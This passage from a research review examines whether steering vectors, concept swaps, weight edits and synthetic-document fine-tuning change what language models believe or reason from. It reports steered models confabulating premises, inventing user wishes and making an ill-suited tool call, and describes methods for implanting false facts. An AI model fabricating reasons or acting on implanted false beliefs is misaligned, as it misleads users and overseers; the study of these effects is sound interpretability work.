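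The swap might also succeed for the wrong reason. "Spider" and "eight" go together, so the direction for "spider" may contain some of the direction for "8". Swapping in "ant" would then bring some "6" along with it, and the model would not have to look up anything about ants. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the depths at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the bridge swap worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, both should have worked at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. (The depth at which the second hop reads its bridge also matters for why propagation can fail.)

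An arithmetic example is more convincing because it puts the same replacement into two different steps. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping 42 for 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. A trace of the answer inside the direction for "63" could not explain both results. They also found a direction for "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in some way that the lens doesn't capture.

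### One swap, several questions

If a model uses a swapped concept in its reasoning, the same swap should change the answers to different questions in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concept "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. These prompts name the country, so they have no hidden bridge, but they test whether one change reaches several consequences.

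The full test had 192 trials, covering four kinds of concept with four questions about each. The expected answer came top in 76 of them, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. Most of the failures came from particular kinds of concept:

| Concept swapped | Expected answer came top |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
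| Number words | 0 of 48 |

When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction before the swap. Swaps of number words may therefore have failed either because the model handles small numbers in some other part of its activations, or because it represents them along different directions from the ones the lens finds for the words. In the second case, the failure would be a limitation of the lens and not evidence about whether the model reasons from numbers.

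Swapping a concept didn't affect every use of it, even when the lens could read the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without stating what language they were in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
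| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed on almost every trial and the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all the tasks, so whether the lens could read the concept did not predict whether the model was using it. Gurnee and colleagues describe writing the next words of a passage as automatic processing, which doesn't need the named concept, and questions about the author or currency as flexible reasoning, which does. (What this separation implies for how models store beliefs is a further question.)

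A simpler reason the model went on writing in Spanish is that the swap covered the question but not the passage, so the model could still copy the language from the passage. A second experiment partly answers this objection because its swap covered every position. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and changed every internal count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "65" instead of "46". When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when it continued the text, it broke its lines in the same place as before. The lens detected no number words during that task, so the swap had almost nothing to change, and the model was tracking line length in some other form.

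The result of a propagation test therefore depends on which consequences the researcher asks about. A model steered to think that a text is French could name Victor Hugo when asked for an author but still write in Spanish. A researcher who asked only about authors would wrongly conclude that the change had spread everywhere.

### Removing the concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted lens directions without replacing them. At each token position, they removed the ten most active directions over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Using the widest band cut accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text was almost unaffected.

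Performance on trivia questions, translation and summarizing also fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model therefore needs these directions for many tasks besides chaining facts. Mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because intermediate steps that are written down no longer have to be held in the activations.

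In a further test, the researchers removed a single concept. Sixty-three prompts hinted at something without naming it, such as France through croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. One question asked the model to name the country, and the other asked it to name a country the sentence did not describe. Removing "France" from the early part of the useful layers made almost no difference to the first question. On the second, the model's probability of wrongly naming France rose about fivefold, an effect that asking only the first question would have missed.

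All these results depend on how Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space, the part of activation space that the lens covers. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the lens directions together can usually express any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a small number of directions, typically at most 25, can express with positive weights. They chose 25 because about that many directions tend to be active at once, but they acknowledge that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

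Their best answer to this worry uses bridge directions found without the lens. For each of 90 two-hop questions, they averaged the model's activations on prompts that implied the same bridge in different ways, subtracted the average for all bridges, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part gave the expected answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When they held the bridge's J-space content at its original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent. The J-space boundary may still be arbitrary, but most of the effect of a swap on these questions depends on the small part inside it.

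### Concepts of more than one word

The lens finds one direction per token, which is a problem for bridge concepts that span several tokens, such as "black hole" or "Tchaikovsky". For example, "black hole" and "black coffee" would share the direction for "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, for such cases. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages in which that word would come next, and compared the model's activations at the end of those passages with its activations elsewhere. Asked the nationality of the man who wrote the music for *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with the template lens directions changed the answer to "German", but swapping only the first token of each name did not.

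Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, found a method that needs fewer resources and tested it on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They ask the model to remember a concept and then have it read an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." To get the concept's direction, they take the model's activations on that sentence and subtract the average of its activations on the same sentence for other concepts.

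They paired questions that ask for the same kind of fact about different bridges, which gave 2,400 swaps on each model. They also tried each half of the swap alone, either deleting the old concept or adding the new one. As a control, they added random directions of the same size. The table gives averages over the five models, as percentages of trials. In a clean swap, the new answer is among the model's ten most probable next tokens and the old answer is not.

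| Intervention | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old and add new | 46.0 | 16.2 | 39.8 |
| Add new only | 40.3 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Delete old only | 4.5 | 36.0 | 1.3 |
| Add random direction | 3.4 | 93.9 | 1.3 |

Deleting the old concept removes the old answer in most trials but rarely produces the new one. This is expected, because deletion doesn't supply a new bridge concept. Steering a proposition towards "false" without supplying a replacement has the same limitation.

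Adding the new concept alone has most of the effect of a full swap, but it often leaves the old answer alongside the new one. In about 30 per cent of the trials where adding alone brought the new answer into the top ten, the old answer was also there. With a full swap, this fell to about 13 per cent. Most steering only adds a vector, so this is some evidence for the earlier concern that steering can support a new proposition without weakening the old one.

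The random control is useful because few numbers of legs are plausible, so a model that no longer represents the spider could answer 6 by chance. Random directions rarely produced the new answer, so chance explains little here. However, these tests required the new answer only to rank in the top ten, which is much easier than ranking first, as Gurnee and colleagues required. Results also varied widely between models, with clean swaps ranging from 15.7 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B to 59.0 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. The template lens reached at most 9.8 per cent, far worse than in the original tests.

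### Flags, countries and capitals

Most of the swaps so far replace the concept that comes just before the answer. A longer chain can show whether a change in one hidden concept carries through to the next. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built such a chain for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model receives an image of a national flag and must answer a question about that country's capital, such as which administrative region the capital is in. This requires it to get from flag to country, from country to capital, and from capital to region.

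Huang and Wang also changed how the swap works. They argue that a single word captures too little of a concept, so they describe each country by a set of lens directions. The set for Canada includes "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". They run the model with the same question on the original flag and then on another country's flag. Then they copy the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions from the second run into the first.

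The larger sets made a big difference on the shorter question about the country's capital. In one example, swapping the single words "Canada" and "Australia" left the answer at Ottawa, while swapping a set of 25 directions changed it to Canberra. Over the whole test on Qwen3-VL-8B, sets of only five directions redirected nearly every answer when Huang and Wang chose them to reconstruct the model's activation. Sets of about eight forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half. A failed single-word swap may therefore mean only that the researcher changed too little of the concept.

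They then tried 40 of the longer questions, on regions, rivers, airport codes, railway stations, legislatures and the opening years of metro systems. Changing only the country could change the final answer. With a Canadian flag and Greek country directions, the answer went from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". This did not always work. When they changed Denmark to Jamaica and asked for the code of the capital's airport, the model replaced Copenhagen's CPH with SIN, but the right code for Kingston is KIN. Many of the RippleEdits failures also involved losing the old answer without getting the right new one.

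Changing both the country and the capital produced more of the expected answers than changing the country alone, for every set of directions tested. This is consistent with some failures occurring at the first step, where changing the country sometimes doesn't update the capital, and changing the capital directly fixes them. Replacing the whole activation gave the expected answer every time, so the model could answer all 40 questions about the new countries.

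The success of the country-only swaps is slightly harder to interpret. Huang and Wang kept the words of the final answer out of the direction sets, but that rule doesn't exclude the capital, so the set for Greece could have contained information about Athens. The copied values also come from a run in which the model had already seen the Greek flag and the question, so at later layers they may reflect part of the computation of the answer. The swaps may therefore have transferred slightly more than the country, which is the usual risk with activation patching.

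A separate test used the same country directions for several questions at once. When Huang and Wang changed Ireland to Tunisia, four of the six answers changed correctly, including the capital (Dublin to Tunis) and the currency code (EUR to TND). The internet domain and telephone calling code did not. Across 51 pairs of countries, calling codes were the hardest to redirect.

They also tested whether the model needs the country to name the capital. They used a plain grey image as the source of the replacement and kept only cases that the model got right with the flag and wrong without it. Putting the country's directions into the grey-image run recovered about 85 per cent of the capitals when they used the largest sets of directions. But when they removed the same directions from the flag run, the answer usually stayed correct. The directions were both sufficient and necessary for the answer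 in only 15 per cent of cases. Across nine models from three families, larger models depended on them less. The model appears to have more than one route from a flag to a capital, so a successful swap shows that one route works but not that the model normally relies on it.

Huang and Wang summarize a study by Zahedi and colleagues (2026) of two-hop questions about capitals. The unnamed state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often. As with the Othello boards, finding a concept at some position does not establish that an edit there will change the model's output.

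### Is a swapped concept a belief?

A steered belief propagates through a two-hop question only if it changes the bridge and the changed bridge then changes the answer. Most of the swaps test only the second step, because the experimenter changes the bridge directly.

Suppose a researcher swaps "France" for "Italy" while the model is working out who heads the government of the Eiffel Tower's country. If the model names Italy's prime minister, it has used the swapped country, but its belief about where the tower is hasn't changed. The same swap would presumably change the answer about the Louvre's country too, so it would fail the control described earlier. Once the researcher turns the swap off, the model will again place the tower in Paris. The spider example has the same gap. Nobody asked the altered model whether ants spin webs, so its answer of 6 could come from a belief that they do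 or just from the concept of ants being active.

The name "workspace" suggests a similar distinction. It comes from global workspace theory, a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for reasoning and report. Huang and Wang describe a 2001 version by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in which a representation becomes available to many mental processes once the workspace amplifies and sustains it. The theory is about access, and people can access ideas they don't believe. For example, they can picture the Eiffel Tower in Rome and work out what would follow.

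Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became much more active along its lens direction, but the reading of a probe for whether code really is Python, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Real Python code changed that reading strongly. They found the same pattern when they asked the model to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalization, with 24 examples of each. An active concept in the J-space can therefore be something the model is only supposing, and swapping it may change what the model supposes without changing what it takes to be true.

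Another result suggests that accepting a claim depends partly on activations outside the J-space. Kawada and Kellis (2026; also summarized by Huang and Wang) compared runs in which a model accepted an answer supplied to it with runs in which it did not. They split the activations into the part that the Jacobian lens can reconstruct and the rest, then swapped each part between the two kinds of run. In Llama and Qwen models, swapping the part the lens can reconstruct left the acceptance rate unchanged, while swapping the rest lowered it. Accepting an answer from a prompt is closer to believing it than having a word in mind is, though it is not quite the same as belief. To make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, rather than just think of Italy, a researcher may therefore have to change more than the J-space.

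## Does steering change what the model reasons from, or only its answer?

When replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, the model has probably looked up how many legs an ant has. But a steering vector can also change the answer by acting directly on the output, and a single question rarely shows which happened. Shih and colleagues designed a task to distinguish these cases. As in Othello, fixed rules determine what should follow from an edit, but in this task the researcher can also change the step after the edit, so that the same edit should lead to a different answer.

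### A hidden bit that depends on order

Each state in the task has two visible bits, such as 01, and one hidden bit. Every move flips one of the visible bits. Whether it also flips the hidden bit depends on the move and the current visible bits, so the order of the moves matters. Starting from 00, flipping the two visible bits in either order leads to 11, but the two orders produce opposite hidden bits.

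The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that supply their rules. Flipping the second visible bit twice with the same move reverses the hidden bit in Q8 but leaves it unchanged in D8.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one before giving the final state. For the test, they supplied a correct list of states up to some point and edited the residual stream at the token for the latest hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28:

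z' = z + Π[μ(s*) − μ(s)]

Here z is the residual stream at that token, s is the current state, s* is the same state with its hidden bit reversed, and μ is the average activation for a state. Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional stream. The researchers found this subspace beforehand by comparing average activations for the two values of the bit. The printed text stays the same.

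Suppose the text gives the state as 11 with a hidden bit of 1, and the edit changes the internal value to 0. The next hidden bit should then be as follows.

| Next move | If the model uses the printed 1 | If the model uses the edited 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the hidden bit | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses the hidden bit | 0 | 1 |

Register agreement is the share of items on which the model's prediction follows from the edited state. (The "register" is the part of the activation that holds the bit.) The selectivity score subtracts the share that follows from the original state:

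selectivity = P(prediction fits the edited state) − P(prediction fits the original state)

A model that always ignored the edit would score −1, and one that guessed would score about 0.

Register agreement was 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8, with selectivity scores of 0.595 and 0.825. Edits in random subspaces of the same size gave an agreement of about 0.02, so the model almost always kept to the original state. The edit used 16 dimensions, but one was enough in Q8 and two in D8.

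A single edit at one layer was enough, although the printed bit and all the earlier moves still implied the original value. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, later layers often used the unaltered moves to restore a flipped disc. One edit may have been enough here because the model had learned to write down every state, so it could take the latest hidden bit from one token instead of working it out again. In Q8, one attention connection at layer 22, from that token to the position of the next prediction, carried nearly all of the effect. Removing it cut selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035. In D8, the effect was spread across more connections, and removing four together cut selectivity by 69 per cent.

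### Changing the next move

Register agreement alone doesn't rule out a push on the answer. A vector that only made the model more likely to say "0" would give the right result in the first row of the table but the wrong one in the second, where the edited state leads to 1. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move for one with the opposite effect on the hidden bit. The share of predictions that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the other move by 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8. As there are only two possible answers, predictions fitted the actual move about 79 per cent of the time in Q8 and 84 per cent in D8.

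Another control tested whether a patch carries over more than the experimenter wants. The researchers copied in an activation from a real prompt with the opposite hidden bit, chosen so that its next hidden bit differed from the one the current move should produce. If the activation had also carried over that next bit, the model would have repeated it. Instead, the model applied the current move on 80 per cent of Q8 items and 90 per cent of D8 items.

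Every move either keeps or reverses the hidden bit, so reversing the stored bit always reverses the next one. An edit that just inverted whatever answer the model was about to give would therefore pass both controls. But this edit pushes the activation towards a particular value, 0 or 1. To get the right answer for either kind of move, later layers have to combine that value with the move, which amounts to using the stored bit.

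When the model wrote its own list of states, the edit still affected its answers several steps later. In D8, 85 per cent of final answers followed from the edited state, compared with 72 per cent in Q8. These figures cover only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit (77 per cent of runs in D8 and 46 per cent in Q8). They are also weaker evidence about the model's internal state than the one-step results, because the altered value is in the text once the model has written down the next state.

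The same edit had no reliable effect on the original model or on one that Shih and colleagues had trained to give only final states. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in all three models, because the text states it. This is another case in which a probe finds information that the model doesn't use, fairly clearly because the two comparison models had not learned to produce the next state from the current one and so had no rule to apply to an edited value. The main result also held in a second model, Mistral 7B, with agreement of 0.93 in Q8 and 0.94 in D8.

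Both models learned this rule through fine-tuning, in a fixed format that reserved a token for the bit. The experiment shows that an edit can change what a language model reasons from. But ordinary facts have no reserved token, so a steering vector for the Eiffel Tower's location may have nothing comparable to change.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, use a similar idea where nobody knows in advance which variable the model stores. They save the model's activation before choosing what to ask next, then apply many operations to it, such as comparing, inverting or drawing an inference. Two activations count as equivalent only if they lead to similar responses across all the operations, so giving the same answer to the current question is not enough. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, a single code shared by all the operations described the responses more compactly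 than a separate code for each. In a test on 16 small models whose structure they knew, the method identified 14 correctly, and one of its two mistakes was to find a shared code in a model that had none.

### Function vectors

Researchers usually build steering vectors from averages over prompts, without first identifying a variable that the model stores. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used example, the function vector. To make one for antonyms, they gave a model lists of words paired with their opposites. They then scrambled the pairs and looked for the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) whose outputs from the unscrambled lists did most to restore the right answers. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs.

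Adding a function vector at one layer made models perform the task without any examples. Over six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8 to 84 per cent in Llama 2 70B, both now old models. The vectors stopped working when added in late layers, so Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself.

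Shih and colleagues built a version of this vector for the hidden bit in Q8. It produced the intended next state on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80 per cent. But only 5.7 to 13.4 per cent of its energy (squared length) lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that holds the register. They conclude that the function vector does not write directly to the register, though they say later layers might convert it into a change to the register.

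The overlap may matter more than it appears to from those percentages. A random vector would have only about 0.4 per cent of its energy in that subspace. The function vector was also 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and their cosine similarity was typically 0.254, so the function vector's component along the edit was about 0.56 times as long as the edit itself. That would move the activation slightly more than halfway from one value of the bit to the other, which could flip it in many cases. The calculation is rough because it combines typical values, but much of the function vector's success could come from its effect on the register. Removing the overlapping part and measuring the success rate again would test this.

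### Is a steered activation like a natural one?

The hidden-bit task is artificial, so Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors on two word tasks: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5 7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. The examples were paired correctly in one version ("dog" with "perro") and shuffled in the other ("dog" with "gato"). If steering works by recreating the state that the correct examples produce, copying that state into a shuffled run should also work, and the vector should not need to be much larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

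Each intervention's score measured how far it moved the model from a wrong answer towards the right one. A score of 1 was the effect of copying in the correct run's activations at the last token, in the chosen layer and every later one, which gave the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run's activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
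| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Copying the natural activation at one layer had almost no effect. The function vector worked, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shrank it to the natural length, its effect almost disappeared.

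The choice of layer probably explains some of this gap. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but the attention heads whose outputs make up the vectors are at least five layers deeper. At layers 7 and 8, those heads have not yet brought task information to the last token, so the correct and shuffled runs may differ very little. That would explain both the small natural difference and the failure of the transplant. A transplant just after those heads might do better. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could form in later layers or be spread over several tokens. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so their results bear on how a successful vector works but don't show how often vectors succeed.

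An edit can change what the model reasons from even if the resulting activation is unlike any natural one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Roughly, prompts can reach only a countable set of isolated points in activation space, and adding a vector almost always gives a point outside that set. By the same reasoning, the edited hidden bit would almost surely match no prompt either, yet the model used it correctly. How far an activation lies from natural ones may still matter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic with days of the week, outputs are more natural when steering follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie than when it moves in a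 straight line.

Removing the function vectors again gives better evidence of how they work. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the model had computed from it in between. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a state of its own, the effect would have survived an early subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, the effect disappeared unless they waited until about layer 18 to 25, depending on the case, to subtract the vector. The effect therefore depended on the added vector still being present for most of the way through the model.

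The vector might still do more than push the model towards particular words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The vectors often worked even where the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer, could not find the right answer at any layer. Even vectors that succeeded over 90 per cent of the time corresponded to incoherent lists of words. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers. In the hidden-bit task, this would correspond to changing the move rather than the state.

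The table supports this reading for Llama, where only the vector for the right task helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect was not specific to the past tense. The wrong answers in this test came from the same set as the right ones, and the examples already showed what kind of word to give. A vector might therefore succeed only by making the model attend more to the new word and less to the mismatched examples.

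A changed instruction can alter many of the model's answers without altering any of its beliefs, and so can a concept that the model is only supposing. The hidden-bit test avoids this problem because the researcher knows which value the edit is meant to change and how each move should affect that value.

### From a conclusion back to its premises

If a model accepts that some premises entail a conclusion and then rejects the conclusion, it must reject at least one premise to stay consistent. Steering a conclusion can therefore test whether belief also propagates backwards, from conclusion to premises. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has also appeared as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, comes close to this test. The categories non-entailment and confabulation come from that paper.

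Cox and colleagues gave five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, sports and social behavior. A difference-of-means probe at the last token before the model began to reason could usually predict its final answer. On three of the four tasks, the probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at least 80 per cent of the time, and often over 99 per cent. It did worst on logic, and Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers while they write.

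Cox and colleagues then added the probe direction, pushing towards the wrong answer, on questions the model had answered correctly, and this flipped over half of the answers. A model so disturbed that it guesses would also change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions, so they also steered with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe direction. As the strength increased, the random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, but the probe direction always flipped more. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random vectors flipped fewer answers than in the smaller models.

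The reasoning given with the flipped answers varied. In one case of non-entailment, the steered model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. It repeated that limes were the cheapest, then called the statement implausible. In a case of confabulation, the model was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. It wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and used this to support the steered answer that Ada came first.

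Non-entailment is evidence against backward propagation, since the conclusion changed and the stated premises did not. It may not show that the model's belief in the conclusion changed, either. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so steering could have overridden correct reasoning when the model wrote its answer. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the final answer.

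Models' answers can also contradict their written reasoning without steering. When Cox and colleagues edited a model's reasoning to imply the opposite answer, the model changed its answer on 52 to 78 per cent of questions about anachronisms, but on 10 to 38 per cent of those about social behavior. In the remaining cases, its answer contradicted the edited reasoning, much as in non-entailment.

Confabulation looks more like backward propagation, because a premise changes to fit the conclusion. But the vector was also active while the model wrote the premise. If the vector represents a general idea such as "implausible", it could distort the premise directly, and the conclusion could then follow by ordinary forward reasoning.

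Many of the flipped answers fit neither pattern. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check their classifications, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Hallucination here means that the reasoning contained a false premise and still did not support the answer. Repeating the classification gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time. Hallucination became more common as steering grew stronger, so much of it probably occurs because steering damages the model's reasoning.

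The method flipped few answers on GPT-OSS 20B, no more than random vectors did. This model was trained to reason at length before answering. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models arrive at their answers during the reasoning, so an edit based on an earlier state has less influence.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They steered the models' decision whether to call a software tool, rather than a belief. At the strongest settings, steering changed the decision in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. A vector of similar length for an unrelated true-or-false distinction changed no decisions.

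How the model's reasoning changed depended on the direction of steering. On one benchmark, steering Qwen towards calling a tool changed 58 decisions that two AI judges classified alike. In 53 of these, the model invented facts or wishes that the user had never expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and then dismissed it. One user asked for a song when the only available tool set the volume. The steered model noticed the mismatch but still decided to set the volume to 100. Steering away from a tool call mostly produced hesitation. One model reasoned that it should not search for a hair salon in Pleasanton because the user had not named the state.

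Like Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept the vector on while the model reasoned, so the vector, rather than the decision, could have produced the model's invented reasons. To test backward propagation directly, a researcher could steer only the conclusion and then ask about a premise in a form where the vector favours neither answer. In the golf example, the question could be "Who finished higher, Mel or Ada?"

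## Do facts learned by training, editing or prompting propagate further?

Researchers can make a model treat a false statement as true by steering it, editing its weights, training it on texts that take the statement for granted, or putting the statement in the prompt. A 2025 study compared the last three methods on a 70-billion-parameter model. Facts introduced by training or prompting affected the model's answers to indirectly related questions, but facts introduced by weight editing mostly did not. Steering has been tested only separately, on other models and with other questions.

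### Weight editing

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about facts that follow from it. They used a model of about 100 million parameters that they had trained to label statements true or false. The statements came in pairs, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", in which the first determines whether the second is true. When the model wrongly labelled a first statement false, they changed its weights until it labelled the statement true, then checked how it labelled the second.

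The edits succeeded almost every time. Afterwards the model labelled 72 to 76 per cent of the second statements correctly, depending on the editing method, up from 58 per cent before the edit. Even the best method removed only about two fifths of the errors. A general shift towards answering "true" probably explains little of the gain, because each edit changed only about one in twenty of the model's answers to other statements.

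The gain shrank or disappeared when Hase and colleagues made ten edits in a row. Accuracy on the second statements was then 61 per cent with ordinary gradient descent and about 50 per cent with networks trained to produce the edits. They also tested whether the unedited model was consistent in the backward direction. For example, if it is false that a viper has a brain, it is also false that a viper is a vertebrate. But when the model labelled a second statement false, it also labelled the first false only 16.5 per cent of the time.

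In another experiment, Hase and colleagues flipped the model's answer to each of 8,642 statements in turn and recorded which other answers changed. On average, one flip changed about 1,100 others, or 13 per cent. They found no logical pattern in which statements affected which. A change can therefore spread widely through a model without following the logical consequences of the flipped statement.

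Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edits on longer chains. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, kept those in which GPT-J, the model from the Eiffel Tower edit, could recall every fact separately, and changed one to four facts in each. One question is which city houses the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

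Each question came in three wordings, and a model passed if it got any of them right. The table gives percentages for GPT-J.

| Editing method | New facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

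The baseline for the edited models is 40.5 per cent, the share of questions the unedited model answered correctly even though it knew every fact. ROME and MEMIT installed most of the new facts, yet accuracy fell to about 7 per cent. Written reasoning raised accuracy with ROME to only about half of the unedited model's score, and it helped less with the other two methods. A weakness of the test is that its main score combines questions in which the new object is the answer with questions in which it is the bridge, whereas RippleEdits separates them.

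Zhong and colleagues also tested 1,868 cases based on real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT installed all of these facts, but the edited models answered 0.3 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Models edited with MEND answered 16 per cent correctly, or 38 per cent when they wrote out their reasoning. On the original facts, the unedited model scored 34 per cent without written reasoning and 47 per cent with it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing certain relations, such as who is head of state.

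Weight editing also did poorly on a newer model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. The model passed 12 per cent of cases after ROME edits and 13 per cent after MEMIT edits, compared with 23 per cent after plain fine-tuning. When it wrote out its reasoning, the fine-tuned model passed 27 per cent, but its steps matched the edited chain in only 6 per cent of cases. Most of its correct answers therefore did not come from reasoning through the new facts in the intended way.

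Two papers from 2026 report better results on multi-hop questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* repeats a ROME edit at several layers. It reports that this raised the score on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but somewhat worsened fluency and performance on unrelated facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* reports that ROME on GPT-2 XL reached 61.5 per cent accuracy on the edited facts and 12.5 per cent on multi-hop questions. Its own method, which also edits the route by which the model uses a fact, raised both scores and narrowed the gap from 49 points to about 25.

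### Training on synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate thousands of texts that presuppose a false claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, and train the model on them. This gives the model far more material than a weight edit does. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with prompting and weight editing, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

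They used 24 false facts in four groups. The most plausible were events dated after the model's training data ended, followed by false versions of slightly earlier events. A third group had subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible were egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true and generated 40,000 documents from it. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME, to edit in each claim.

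Three tests measured propagation. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they included tasks like these:

- Downstream tasks: write the code for a smart oven.
- Causal implications: describe the temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery.
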